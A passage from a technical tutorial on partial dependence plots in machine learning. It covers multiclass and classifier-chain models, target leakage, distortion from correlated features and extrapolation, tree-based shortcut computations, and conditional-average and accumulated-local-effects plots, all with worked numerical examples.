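The result also depends on each applicant appearing in the table once per class. Suppose A and B defaulted, the other four repaid, and the table pairs each applicant only with their recorded outcome. The income curve then falls from 0.67 to 0.63. It shows the average probability of the recorded outcomes, which mixes probabilities of default with probabilities of repayment.

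### Scores that don't sum to 1

The K class probabilities implied by AdaBoost.MH need not sum to 1, because, as Friedman and colleagues show, the algorithm in effect fits a separate model for each class against all the others. The curve for an ordinary feature is the sum of the K probabilities, averaged over the rows and divided by K. If three classes get average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at one value of a feature and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at another, the curve rises from 0.3 to 0.5. When each row can have only one class, that rise comes from the inconsistency of the three models, though it looks like an effect of the feature.

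When rows can have several labels, the total of a row's outputs across all labels is the expected number of labels. *Classifier Chains for Multi-label Classification* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2009) lists a yeast dataset with 14 possible labels and an average of 4.24 per row. A model that predicted the right average number of labels would have outputs averaging 4.24/14, or about 0.30. If a feature's curve rose from 0.25 to 0.35, the expected number of labels would rise from 3.5 to 4.9, but the curve wouldn't show which labels had become more likely.

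The curve also depends on the output scale. Centred logits sum to 0 in every row, so their curves are flat at 0. The log-odds of each class against the rest also give a flat curve at 0 with two classes, but not with three or more. The three log-odds average −0.73 for probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and −1.00 for 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, so a feature that makes the model more certain can produce a falling curve even when the probabilities sum to 1.

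The PDP of an ordinary feature on the score scale is easy to misread because it averages each row's scores over the K classes. This average keeps only the part that all K scores share, which doesn't affect which class scores highest. If the model assigns each row to its highest-scoring class, the PDP therefore doesn't show how the feature affects the decision.

### Fixing the label

The missing information is in the two-way plot of a feature and the label:

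PD(v, k) = (1/N) Σ_i p_k(v, x_C^(i)).

For each k, this is the ordinary per-class curve. In the loan example, the first two rows of the table give its values at incomes of 20 and 50.

However, the label uses up one of the two inputs that a two-way plot can show. The loan model's two-way plot of income and debt is 0.5 in every cell, even though large debts make a low income much riskier. Showing that interaction requires a three-way plot of income, debt and label, which takes more computation and more panels. If the class were an output, a heatmap of income and debt for the default class would be enough.

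A simpler approach is to take the label out of the plotting problem. The analyst goes back to the N original rows and defines a function for each class, g_k(x) = f(x, k), which fills in the class label before calling the model. If the label is encoded as 0/1 columns, the function must set all of them. Standard software can then plot one or two ordinary features of g_k. When the scores should sum to 1 but don't, the function can also convert them to consistent probabilities before averaging.

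Fixing the label gives every row the same class, so setting it to setosa in the iris data mislabels the 100 flowers from the other two species. Labels depend strongly on the other features, so in most models these would be very unusual inputs. AdaBoost.MH is an exception because its training table includes every mismatched pair of flower and label, with −1 as the target. Fixing the label therefore adds no unfamiliar combinations, although the overwritten petal length might still be a poor match for the recorded petal width.

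Many versions of the algorithm avoid the problem by returning all K scores at once. Friedman and colleagues found no clear advantage in building one large tree with the class as an input, so they grew a separate tree for each class. *The return of AdaBoost.MH* (2013) uses trees with K outputs, and *Factorized AdaBoost.MH Achieves the Same Convergence Rate as AdaBoost.MH* (2026) also treats the model as a function from x to K scores. For these models, the usual per-class plots are enough.

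### Earlier labels in a classifier chain

Classifier chains are for rows that can have several labels. Read and colleagues put the labels in some order and train a two-class model for each label. The first model uses only the ordinary features. Each later model also receives a 0/1 column for every earlier label, so the chain can use the tendency of some labels to occur together.

The flat-at-1/K result doesn't apply here, because each model predicts only its own label. But an earlier label can hide the effects of the features that predict it. *Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chain that predicts obesity and then uses it to predict psoriasis, a skin disease. Exercise and diet may affect the psoriasis prediction only through obesity. An explanation of the psoriasis model alone would then show no contribution from exercise or diet, and a doctor might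 conclude that patients can do nothing about their risk.

Suppose the chain predicts obesity for every inactive patient and no active ones, and gives a psoriasis probability of 0.10 with obesity and 0.04 without. If the analyst overwrites the activity column but not the obesity column, the curve is flat. If the analyst reruns the whole chain after changing activity, the probability falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The flat curve is correct for the second model with obesity held fixed, but the full chain's curve shows what the system would predict for a more active patient.

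The order of the labels can also change the plots. Ayad and colleagues tested chains on two binary features, x₁ and x₂, with three labels: AND (both are 1), OR (at least one is 1) and XOR (exactly one is 1). Their models were logistic regressions, which can't learn XOR from x₁ and x₂ alone. When AND and OR both came before XOR, the XOR model relied on those two labels, and x₁ and x₂ received no direct credit. The features did receive direct credit when only one of the two labels came before XOR.

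For PDPs, the difference can be large. Suppose the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. A model that returns 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0 has a flat curve for x₁ at 0.5. A second model that returns 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND is at least 1 makes the same predictions for all four real combinations, but its curve for x₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.75 because overwriting x₁ leaves the AND column unchanged. One of the altered rows has both features at 1 and AND at 0, which is impossible. Rerunning the chain gives both models the same flat curve at 0.5.

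Ayad and colleagues instead divide an earlier label's credit among the features that helped predict it, in proportion to their contributions. In the XOR example, this gives x₁ and x₂ the credit the standard method misses. By default, though, the method ignores the signs of the contributions, so it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. For a PDP, rerunning the chain is more direct and needs no rule for dividing credit.

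An analyst also has to choose between recorded and predicted labels when averaging. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019) point out in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* that a chain trains on the true earlier labels but has to use its own predictions for new rows. If 40% of patients are obese but the chain predicts obesity for 50%, the average psoriasis probability in the example is 0.064 with recorded labels and 0.070 with predicted ones.

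Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each of ten earlier predictions has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the next model receives ten correct labels only about 60% of the time. On two of three benchmark datasets, Senge and colleagues found that chains soon did worse than separate models for each label, and that the gap grew towards the end of the chain. Plots based on the recorded labels therefore show the later models with more accurate inputs than they will receive in use, so plots based on the predicted labels are better for understanding the deployed system.

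Computing partial dependence on an earlier label in a classifier chain creates rows whose label contradicts their other features. If those features include height and weight, setting obesity to 1 for everyone creates slim patients labelled "obese". A chain's training data contains few or no such combinations, unlike AdaBoost.MH's.

### The answer left among the inputs

Leakage means that a model's inputs include information about the answer that would not legitimately be available when making a real prediction. The simplest case is a copy of the target column left among the inputs. If the model learns to return this column, the column's PDP rises from 0 to 1, and the PDPs for all other inputs are flat at the share of rows labeled 1. If two of the six loan applicants defaulted, the curves for income and debt would both be flat at 0.33.

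Real leaks can be harder to recognise. In *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, Galal (2026) examined Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset for training models to detect attacks on networks of industrial devices. Its instructions call for one-hot encoding seven columns. In four of them, the placeholder for an absent value is "0" in normal traffic and "0.0" in attack traffic, because separate program runs processed the two sets of files. One-hot encoding turns the two spellings into different categories, so any one of the four columns identifies every attack in the 157,800 rows.

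Five of the six standard classifiers that Galal tested had 100% accuracy in all 15 test runs. After Galal corrected the data, their accuracy ranged from 87% to 98%, compared with about 85% for always guessing "attack". If one of the original models used only one leaking column, its partial dependence plots for genuine traffic measurements would be flat at about 0.85.

Several leaking columns can make the step less obvious. Suppose a forest's trees are divided equally among four 0/1 copies of the label, with each tree using one copy. Overwriting one copy changes the output of only a quarter of the trees, so each copy's curve rises by 0.25. An analyst could mistake the copies for four moderately useful features. Galal's test, which trains a small decision tree on each column alone and checks its accuracy on new rows, is more reliable here. The four leaking columns all scored 100%. The analyst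 has to load the columns as text for this test, because loading them as numbers makes "0" and "0.0" identical.

Testing one column at a time can still miss a label that depends on several columns. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026), in *AquaSense-ICS*, describe a water-quality benchmark whose labels came from a threshold rule on eight of the inputs. A decision tree trained on those eight columns recovered the label with 99.5% accuracy. PDPs for such a model could show steps at plausible thresholds, but these would only reproduce the rule that generated the labels.

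Target encoding can cause a partial leak. It replaces a category with a statistic of the outcome, such as the default rate among applicants with the same employer. If an employer has only one applicant, that rate is the applicant's own outcome. With 100 applicants, each outcome has little influence on the rate. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) uses this property to vary the strength of the leak in its experiments. When the model learns from leaked outcomes, the partial dependence curve for employer may look steep even if employers have no real predictive value.

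Fixing the label and plotting each class separately doesn't help with leakage. If the model returns the leaked label, fixing it at 1 makes every other curve flat at 1. The analyst has to remove the leaking column, or recompute it without the row's own outcome, and then retrain the model. Deleting the column only from the plots would leave the other curves flat, because the model would still depend on it.

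## How correlated inputs distort the curve

To compute each point on a partial dependence curve, software sets the chosen feature to the same value in every row and leaves the other features as recorded. The other features therefore have the same distribution at every point, even if they vary with the chosen feature in the data. In the loan data, two of the three applicants with incomes under 30 have debts over 10, and none of the three with higher incomes does. But two of the six altered rows have debts over 10 whether the software sets every income to 20 or to 50. At 50, those two rows have a combination of income and debt that no applicant in the data has.

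A model extrapolates when it makes predictions at combinations of inputs that are rare or absent in its training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model with inputs for sex and pregnancy, which would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. Indicator columns are an extreme case because the encoding makes some combinations impossible. With other correlated features, it is often unclear whether a combination is impossible or just unusual.

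A small example shows how much weight these rows can have. Suppose two 0/1 features each equal 1 in half of the rows and agree in 90% of all rows. The table shows three classifiers that give the same outputs whenever the features agree.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Share of rows | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
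| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When feature 1 is set to 1 in every row, feature 2 is still 0 in half of the rows. The curve's height at 1 is therefore the unweighted average of the outputs in the last two lines of the table, although one line describes nine times as many real rows as the other. The same happens at 0, so cells that hold 10% of the data get half the weight in the curve. The curve for feature 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for classifier A, is flat at 0.5 for B and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 for C.

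If the two features agreed in every row, the three classifiers would match on all the data and still have these three curves. Given the outputs of 0.2 and 0.8 where the features agree, the change in the curve is

0.3 + ½[f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)],

which can be anything from −0.2 to 0.8. The loan data have the same problem. The original model and its additive variant from the first section give identical outputs for all six applicants, but partial dependence at an income of 50 is 0.10 for one and 0.20 for the other.

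An accuracy test is unlikely to reveal an error in a sparse cell. If a classifier's output for (1, 0) is wrong by 0.4, the curve at 1 is wrong by 0.2, but the average error over real rows rises by only 0.02. More data can help if the combination is rare, since 10,000 rows would include about 500 in each of the mismatched cells, but it can't help if the combination never occurs.

### Accurate predictions, inaccurate curves

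Apley and Zhu demonstrated the problem with a simulation. They drew 200 rows along the line x₂ = x₁ and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to both features. This makes the features strongly correlated, but their effects can still be separated.

At x₁ = 0.3, about 95% of real rows would have x₂ between 0.16 and 0.44. Partial dependence at 0.3 instead sets x₁ to 0.3 in all 200 rows and keeps their x₂ values. If the line runs from 0 to 1, about 70% of these altered rows have x₂ outside 0.16 to 0.44, where there are hardly any data.

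In their first example, the numeric outcome is x₁ + x₂², with no noise. They fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, a size chosen by testing trees on held-out rows. The PDP for x₁ was much too high at values around 0.2, and the PDP for x₂ was much too low at small values. The tree's predictions in the two empty corners of the scatterplot caused both errors.

At x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.8, the true outcome is 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84. There are no training rows nearby, so a tree that has separated the rows by x₂ will use a leaf filled with rows near (0.8, 0.8) and predict about 1.44, which is 0.6 too high. At x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, the true outcome is also 0.84, but the same tree will use rows near (0.2, 0.2) and predict about 0.24, which is 0.6 too low. A tree that separated the rows by x₁ would reverse the two errors, yet both trees could be very accurate for real rows.

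Apley and Zhu's second example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the outcome and uses a neural network with ten hidden nodes. On held-out rows, the network explained 96.5% to 97.5% of the variance, about as much as the noise allows. They then repeated the simulation 50 times, with new data and a newly trained network each time. In many of the repetitions, the PDPs were too inaccurate to help much in understanding the true effects. Near-perfect predictions on held-out data therefore don't guarantee a correct curve, because those data have the same gaps as the training data.

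### What models do away from the data

Hooker had published a similar example in 2007. The later paper with Mentch looks at why random forests and neural networks go wrong in different ways. The published version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, adds Zhou as an author.

In one simulation, Hooker and Mentch generated 200 rows with two features, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect. A random forest learned this fairly well where there were data, but its output also depended on x₂ in the corners of the feature space that had no data.

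A tree's prediction is an average over the training rows in one leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must extend up or across until it includes some data. At x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, for example, the true outcome is 0.9. Some trees use a leaf that extends up to the rows near (0.9, 0.9) and return about 0.9, while others use one that extends left to the rows near (0.1, 0.1) and return about 0.1. If a quarter of the trees return the lower value, the forest returns 0.70. Changing x₂ to 0.9 raises the output to 0.9, so x₂ appears to matter.

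This error is a bias, so retraining the forest with another random seed will not remove it. With neural networks, the main problem was variability. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on simulated data of the same kind and found that the networks' outputs differed from one another much more away from the data than near it. In both types of model, ICE curves followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data but could differ greatly from it elsewhere.

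Classifiers can also predict extreme probabilities for combinations of feature values that don't occur in the data. Suppose a logistic regression has log-odds of 20·(x₁ − x₂) and the features are distributed as in Apley and Zhu's simulation. In about 95% of real rows, the features differ by less than 0.14, so the log-odds lie between −2.8 and 2.8 and the probabilities between 0.06 and 0.94. No row combines x₁ = 0.9 with x₂ = 0.1, though each value is ordinary by itself, and at that point the log-odds are 16 and the probability is 0.9999999.

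The PDP for x₁ in this model rises from 0.11 at x₁ = 0.1 to 0.89 at x₁ = 0.9. At x₁ = 0.5, about 70% of the altered rows have probabilities below 0.06 or above 0.94, compared with 5% of real rows. The curve correctly averages the model's outputs, but most of those outputs are much closer to 0 or 1 than any that could be checked against the data.

Many neural classifiers behave similarly. If a network's log-odds are piecewise linear, as with the widely used ReLU units, then along any straight line they eventually change at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, the probability approaches 0 or 1 as the line continues. Overwriting keeps each feature within its usual range, so the altered rows may not be far enough away to reach these extremes, but the logistic regression shows that the distance doesn't have to be very large. Trees can't predict beyond the values in their leaves, but a leaf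 that contains only defaulters may still return a probability of 1 for every row that lands in it, however little the row resembles them.

Extrapolation can also affect which features an analyst plots. Permutation importance, a common way to rank features, measures how much a model's accuracy falls when one column is shuffled, and the shuffling creates the same kind of mismatched rows. Hooker and Mentch tested it on ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. With random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above three other features that had equally large true effects, and often above one with a larger effect. With linear models, the ranking was correct. An analyst who plots the top-ranked features may therefore choose those with the least reliable curves.

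A similar discrepancy appeared in data on hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important in the standard permutation ranking of a random forest, but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after shuffling the temperature column.

### When correlation does little harm

Correlation doesn't distort every curve. If a model is a sum of one term per feature, partial dependence recovers each term exactly, up to a constant, as the first section showed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, note that this holds regardless of how the features depend on each other. The altered rows may be just as unrealistic, but changing the feature shifts the output by the same amount in every row. Correlation therefore doesn't distort a log-odds PDP for a logistic regression without interaction terms, though it can distort one in probabilities.

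A model that can learn interactions may learn false ones where it has no data, even if the true relationship is additive. Kronseder, in *PDP and Correlated Features*, compared several types of model on simulated data with 500 rows, three features and a correlation of 0.9 between two of them. When the outcome was the sum of the three features, the linear model's PDPs remained accurate. The random forest's PDPs were not much worse than with independent features, where they were already inaccurate at the ends of the range. The support vector machine's curves had the right shape but were too flat. When one correlated feature had a wave-shaped effect instead of a linear one, the forest and the support vector machine both distorted the curves for the correlated pair.

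Kronseder also tried two features that were exact copies of each other. The linear model assigned all of their joint effect to one copy and none to the other, so one PDP was twice as steep as it should have been and the other was flat. This happened because the data contain no information about how to divide the effect, not because a badly behaved model was extrapolating.

A milder form of this distortion appeared in a model of daily bicycle rentals that had both the temperature and the "feels like" temperature as inputs. Each input's PDP was flatter than when the model had only that one, and neither showed the full effect of warm weather. To see the full effect, an analyst can vary the two together, or leave one out and retrain the model.

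It can be hard to tell whether correlation has distorted a curve, as a medical example shows. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, predicted heart disease from 13 features of 270 patients. They trained a random forest on 80% of the patients and used the rest for the plots. Two of the features are age and the maximum heart rate reached in a stress test. Older patients tend to reach lower rates, and a high rate is generally a sign of fitness.

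To compute partial dependence at age 70, the software gives that age to every patient, including younger ones with heart rates that a 70-year-old is unlikely to reach. If the model predicts lower risk at higher heart rates, these unlikely combinations lower the curve at older ages, and the plot understates how much risk rises with age.

The actual PDP rises most steeply between the ages of 52 and 60, which is plausible, but it also falls implausibly between 30 and 43. Wright and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of patients under 40 or over 70, and to the younger patients having more heart disease than young people in general, probably because of how the study selected its patients. Neither reason involves the correlation with heart rate. An alternative plot designed for correlated features had nearly the same shape, so the correlation may have distorted the curve only slightly.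 Wright and colleagues suggest that the correlated features may have similar effects without interacting strongly, but add that the model may have failed to capture the correlation.

Even a model that extrapolates correctly can have an unhelpful PDP. Kronseder imagines a formula that predicts the size of a potato from the amounts of soil and water. More of both gives a larger potato, but too much or too little water for the amount of soil kills the plant, and the size is zero. All the farmers in the data know this and keep the two in proportion, but the PDP for soil still averages in dead plants at every point. The predictions of zero are correct, but the curve doesn't show what happens when a competent farmer uses more soil, because that farmer would also use more water.

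### Two computations that disagree

Correlation causes a further problem for tree-based models because it makes two standard ways of computing partial dependence give different answers. One method overwrites the plotted feature's column in every row. The other, Friedman's shortcut, uses only the tree and is the default for some models in scikit-learn and R. At a split on any feature other than the plotted one, the shortcut follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows at that node that took it. For the first section's loan tree that splits first on income, the curve's height at an income of 20 was 0.50 with the shortcut and 0.40 with overwriting. The heights differ because low earners have more debt and only low earners reach the debt split. Both methods give 0.10 at an income of 50, so the curve falls by 0.40 with the shortcut and by 0.30 with overwriting.

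The blog post *Partial Dependence Trees* compares the methods on a small tree that predicts survival on the Titanic from two yes/no features: whether the passenger was an adult man and whether they travelled first class. For adult men, the predicted survival rate is 0.169 with overwriting and 0.164 with the shortcut. For everyone else, the rates are 0.707 and 0.718, respectively. The methods agree exactly for travelling first class, as one would expect if the tree splits first on being an adult man, because the shares at the root come from the whole dataset, while those further down come from only part of it.

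Depending on the order of the splits, the shortcut can return partial dependence, the conditional average (the average output among rows that have the given value) or something in between. For the loan tree above, it returns 0.50, which is also the average for the three applicants with incomes under 30. When the same model splits first on debt, it returns 0.40, the same as overwriting. The post's conclusion that the shortcut computes the conditional average is therefore true for the first tree but not in general.

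The differences can be substantial in practice. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) introduced FastPD, which quickly computes what overwriting would give, in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*. They prove that a widely used method for explaining individual predictions, which relies on the same approximation as Friedman's shortcut, can give different explanations for two trees with identical predictions. The method can also stay wrong however much data the analyst adds. In their simulations with a correlation of only 0.3, its error didn't shrink as the sample grew, while FastPD's did.

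They also compared the methods on 96 public datasets. For each, they trained boosted trees and measured the size of the leading effects, including interactions. The shortcut's results differed from FastPD's by more than 30% in 33 datasets. FastPD run with only 50 rows differed by that much in 18 datasets, and with 100 rows in nine. A small random sample of rows was therefore usually a better approximation than the shortcut. They suggest that an analyst who can't use all the rows compute the curve with 100 and check that it hardly changes with 200.

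One example is a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the FastPD estimates, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the prediction for husbands of prime working age and was close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The shortcut estimated the interaction as zero for both, which would suggest that age has the same effect on a husband's predicted income as on a wife's.

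The shortcut is also limited when an analyst applies a model to a new population. According to the scikit-learn guide, the "recursion" method uses the supplied data only to choose the grid and takes the other features from the training data. A bank that supplies its newest customers' records will therefore get a curve that still reflects its old customers. Overwriting avoids this problem and does not depend on split order, but it uses more of the unrealistic rows. The shortcut can leave some of them out, but only if the splits come in the right order.

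### Checking where the data are

The simplest check is to mark the recorded values along the horizontal axis, as Friedman did at each decile. In the heart disease plot, marks would show how few patients are under 40 or over 70. Software can also leave out the ends of the range. By default, scikit-learn draws the curve only from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the feature.

Neither measure detects unusual combinations. In Apley and Zhu's simulation, the values of x₁ are spread fairly evenly, so marks on the axis would not reveal the problem, although most of the altered rows at each point are far from the data. The analyst can find these combinations with a scatterplot of the chosen feature against each feature it strongly correlates with. A vertical line through the plot at any value shows which combinations the PDP uses there.

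To measure the problem, the analyst can count how many altered rows at each grid value have a similar real row. In the loan data, if rows count as similar when they fall on the same side of every model threshold, all six altered rows have a match at an income of 20, but only four do at 50. What counts as similar is a matter of judgement, especially with many features, but a sharp drop in the count along the curve is a useful warning.

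Plotting two correlated features together solves part of the problem, because the software sets both values and the analyst can leave out combinations that don't occur. The pdp package can restrict the grid to the convex hull of the data. This works well for Apley and Zhu's data, where the hull is a narrow band along the diagonal, so the plot omits the two empty corners.

A hull doesn't exclude gaps in the middle of the data. Kronseder deleted all the rows in which two strongly correlated features were both between 0 and 1.5, and the resulting PDPs for each feature were far from the true effects. Such a gap would be inside the hull if there were data on both sides of it. The hull also covers only the two plotted features, so the altered rows may still be unrealistic because of a third feature.

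ICE curves can be marked to show which parts of a plot the data support. Hooker and Mentch draw each line solid over the range of values that is plausible given the row's other features, and dotted elsewhere. If most of the lines are dotted at some value, the PDP there depends mainly on extrapolation. Analysts know the plausible range in a simulation but have to estimate it for real data. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that ICE curves without such markings don't show how severe the extrapolation is.

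Hooker and Mentch warn that averaging only the solid parts could be strongly misleading. The average would include mainly applicants with large debts at low incomes and mainly applicants with small debts at high incomes. Some of the effect of debt would then appear in the curve as an effect of income.

Another check is to retrain the model several times and compare the curves. This is particularly useful for neural networks, whose outputs vary most where data are scarce. It is less useful for random forests, because the retrained forests can all make the same mistake. Comparing different types of model is better. If a forest and a network predict real cases equally well but have very different curves, extrapolation is a likely cause.

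Hooker's proposal from 2007 changes the calculation itself. For a feature x₁, it looks for a function f₁ of that feature and a function f₋₁ of all the others that together minimise

∫ [f(x) − f₁(x₁) − f₋₁(x₋₁)]² p(x) dx,

where p(x) is the density of the data. Errors count heavily where there are many rows and hardly at all where there are none, so the model's output in empty regions has little influence on f₁. The drawback is that the analyst has to estimate both p(x), which is difficult with many features, and f₋₁, which is nearly as complicated as the original model. Hooker and Mentch describe a simpler version that fits a sum of one curve per feature to the model's outputs for real rows. It needs no invented rows, but it leaves out interactions.

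These checks also matter when a model's supplier has an interest in how the model looks. Someone could change the model's predictions for inputs unlike those in the data, which would make a plot misleading without changing the predictions for real cases.

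## Conditional averages and accumulated local effects

An M plot graphs the conditional average from the first section. It averages the model's output over rows that already have the chosen value, instead of overwriting a column. Few rows share exactly the same income, so in practice the average covers rows in a small window around x_S. In the simulation from the previous section, x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal in every row, so the M plot at x₁ = 0.3 uses only rows with x₂ near 0.3 and avoids the empty regions that distort the PDP.

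However, the other features also change along an M plot, and the curve includes their effects. Suppose a classifier's log-odds are 2x₁, and it ignores its second input, x₂. Both features are standard normal (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of r. Among rows with a given x₂, the average of x₁ is r·x₂, so the M plot for x₂ is a line with a slope of 2r. If r is 0.9, the slope is 1.8, close to the slope of 2 for x₁, but the PDP for x₂ is flat because changing x₂ never changes a prediction.

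An M plot can also hide an effect. If the log-odds are x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is −0.95, the M plot for x₁ has a slope of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, although raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed adds 1 to the log-odds. In regression, statisticians call this problem omitted variable bias. When an analyst leaves out a relevant variable, the coefficients of correlated variables absorb part of its effect.

### Averaging changes instead of levels

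Apley and Zhu proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both unrealistic rows and this bias. Like an M plot, ALE uses rows near each value of the feature, but it averages changes in the output instead of the output itself. For a smooth model, the curve for feature j is

ALE(x_j) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z ] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from about the lowest recorded value up to x_j. The derivative ∂f/∂x_j is the local effect, the rate at which the output changes when only feature j changes. A tree's output has steps, so its derivative is useless, and the algorithm takes differences across short intervals instead:

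1. Cut the feature's range into K intervals with breakpoints z₀, z₁, …, z_K. Apley and Zhu use quantiles, which put about the same number of rows in each interval.
2. For every row in an interval, run the model with the feature set to the interval's upper end and again with it set to the lower end. Subtract the second output from the first.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right to get the curve's height at each breakpoint.
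5. Shift the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Before the last step, the height at z_m is

Σ (1/n_k) Σ [ f(z_k, x_C^(i)) − f(z_(k−1), x_C^(i)) ],

where the outer sum runs over intervals k = 1, …, m and the inner sum over the n_k rows in interval k.

With three intervals, the loan data give the following income curve. It starts at 0 before centring and at 0.13 afterwards.

| Income interval | Applicants | Average difference | Height at upper end | Height after centring |
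|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 | A, B | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 25 to 50 | C, D | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.07 |
| 50 to 70 | E, F | 0 | −0.2 | −0.07 |

The ALE curve falls by 0.2, while partial dependence falls by 0.3 and the conditional average by 0.4. Only C and D cross the threshold at 30, and both have small debts. The ALE calculation therefore never evaluates the model on an applicant with a high income and a large debt, a combination absent from the data.

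The subtraction in step 2 also removes the other features' own effects. If the output is x₁ + x₂², each difference for x₁ is (z_k + x₂²) − (z_(k−1) + x₂²) = z_k − z_(k−1), whatever the row's x₂. ALE therefore recovers each term of an additive model up to a constant, as partial dependence does, and the curve for a feature the model doesn't use is flat. If a classifier is additive in log-odds, this holds for curves on the log-odds scale, but the PD and ALE curves can differ on the probability scale.

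In Apley and Zhu's simulation, the regression tree's ALE curves were close to the true effects of both features, unlike its PDPs. The two M plots nearly matched each other because each mixed the effects of both features. With neural networks, the ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 repetitions.

Chang and Chang (2025), in *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, point out that ALE's altered rows are always within one interval's width of a real row. A model that is accurate near the data is therefore usually accurate where ALE uses it.

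ALE also takes little computation, because it needs two predictions per row however many intervals there are. Apley and Zhu timed ALE and PDPs on census records of 30,162 people, using a 6,000-tree boosted classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A single-feature ALE curve with 500 intervals took about 9 seconds, and a PDP with 100 grid values took about 9 minutes. For a pair of features, ALE took 15 seconds and the PDP took 35 minutes. The two kinds of plot looked nearly identical, so on these data the main benefit of ALE was speed.

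### Three curves for one interaction

The three methods can disagree even when the model is known exactly and extrapolates perfectly. Suppose the log-odds are x₁·x₂, with the same standard normal features as before.

Partial dependence on x₁ is x₁·E[X₂], which is 0 everywhere because X₂ averages 0. For the M plot, the average of X₂ among rows with a given x₁ is r·x₁, so the height is x₁·(r·x₁) = r·x₁². For ALE, the local effect of x₁ is x₂, which averages r·z among rows with x₁ = z. Adding up r·z from 0 to x₁ gives r·x₁²/2, and since X₁² averages 1, centring gives r·(x₁² − 1)/2. (An early version of Apley and Zhu's paper omits the division by 2, but the definition of ALE requires it.)

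With a correlation of 0.9, the heights in log-odds are:

| Curve | Formula | x₁ = −2 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M plot | r·x₁² | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 |
| ALE | r·(x₁² − 1)/2 | 1.35 | −0.45 | 1.35 |

All three plots are correct. The PDP is flat because setting x₁ to 2 for everyone raises the log-odds of people with a positive x₂ and lowers those of people with a negative x₂ by the same amount on average. The M plot shows the average log-odds of existing groups, which are about 3.6 for people with x₁ near 2 and about 0 for people with x₁ near 0. The slope of the ALE curve at x₁ = 2 is 1.8, the average effect per unit of a small increase in x₁ for people whose x₁ is already near 2.

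The M plot rises twice as much as the ALE curve because x₂ tends to rise with x₁, and each feature contributes half the increase. With a correlation of 0, all three curves are flat. Apley and Zhu argue that when an interaction is this strong, it is unclear whether a single-feature curve is meaningful. They recommend looking at the pair of features together.

### Describing the model or describing the data

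An M plot can give the wrong answer about how a fitted model works. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, argue that a feature the model never uses should have zero importance, and that a feature's importance in an additive model should depend only on its own term. PD and ALE curves meet the equivalent standards for curves, but M plots fail both. A lender who wants to know whether a model uses age should therefore not rely on an M plot, since the curve could slope only because older applicants have higher incomes.

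An M plot describes cases that exist, so an analyst can check it against records. The loan model's average output for applicants with incomes under 30 is 0.50, and the lender can compare this with the share of those applicants who defaulted. The lender can't check the partial dependence of 0.40 this way, because it includes applicants whose incomes were never that low. A regulator may also want to know how predictions differ between older and younger applicants, which an M plot can show even if the model doesn't use age.

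*TWICE* (Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026), a study of wages in Portugal, shows how much the choice of plot can matter. Larger firms tend to pay more, but this premium disappeared from the PD and ALE plots of a model that included other characteristics of workers and firms. Bakirov and colleagues suggest that larger firms pay more because they employ more skilled workers and have other characteristics associated with high wages. An M plot would presumably still show the premium, which would be useful for describing pay at large firms but misleading about how firm size affects the model's predictions.

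A similar dispute concerns importance scores. Zhu and Apley say that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prefer scores that replace a feature's values only with ones that are plausible given the other features. These scores avoid extrapolation but understate the importance of a feature strongly correlated with another, which Zhu and Apley consider as serious a problem as extrapolation. In their example, two features have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation. A score that divides up the variance of the output would be near zero for both, although both would matter if someone could later control them separately.

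ALE takes its local effects from the model but their weights from the data, so the curve can change when the model doesn't. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, demonstrates this with the formula

200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

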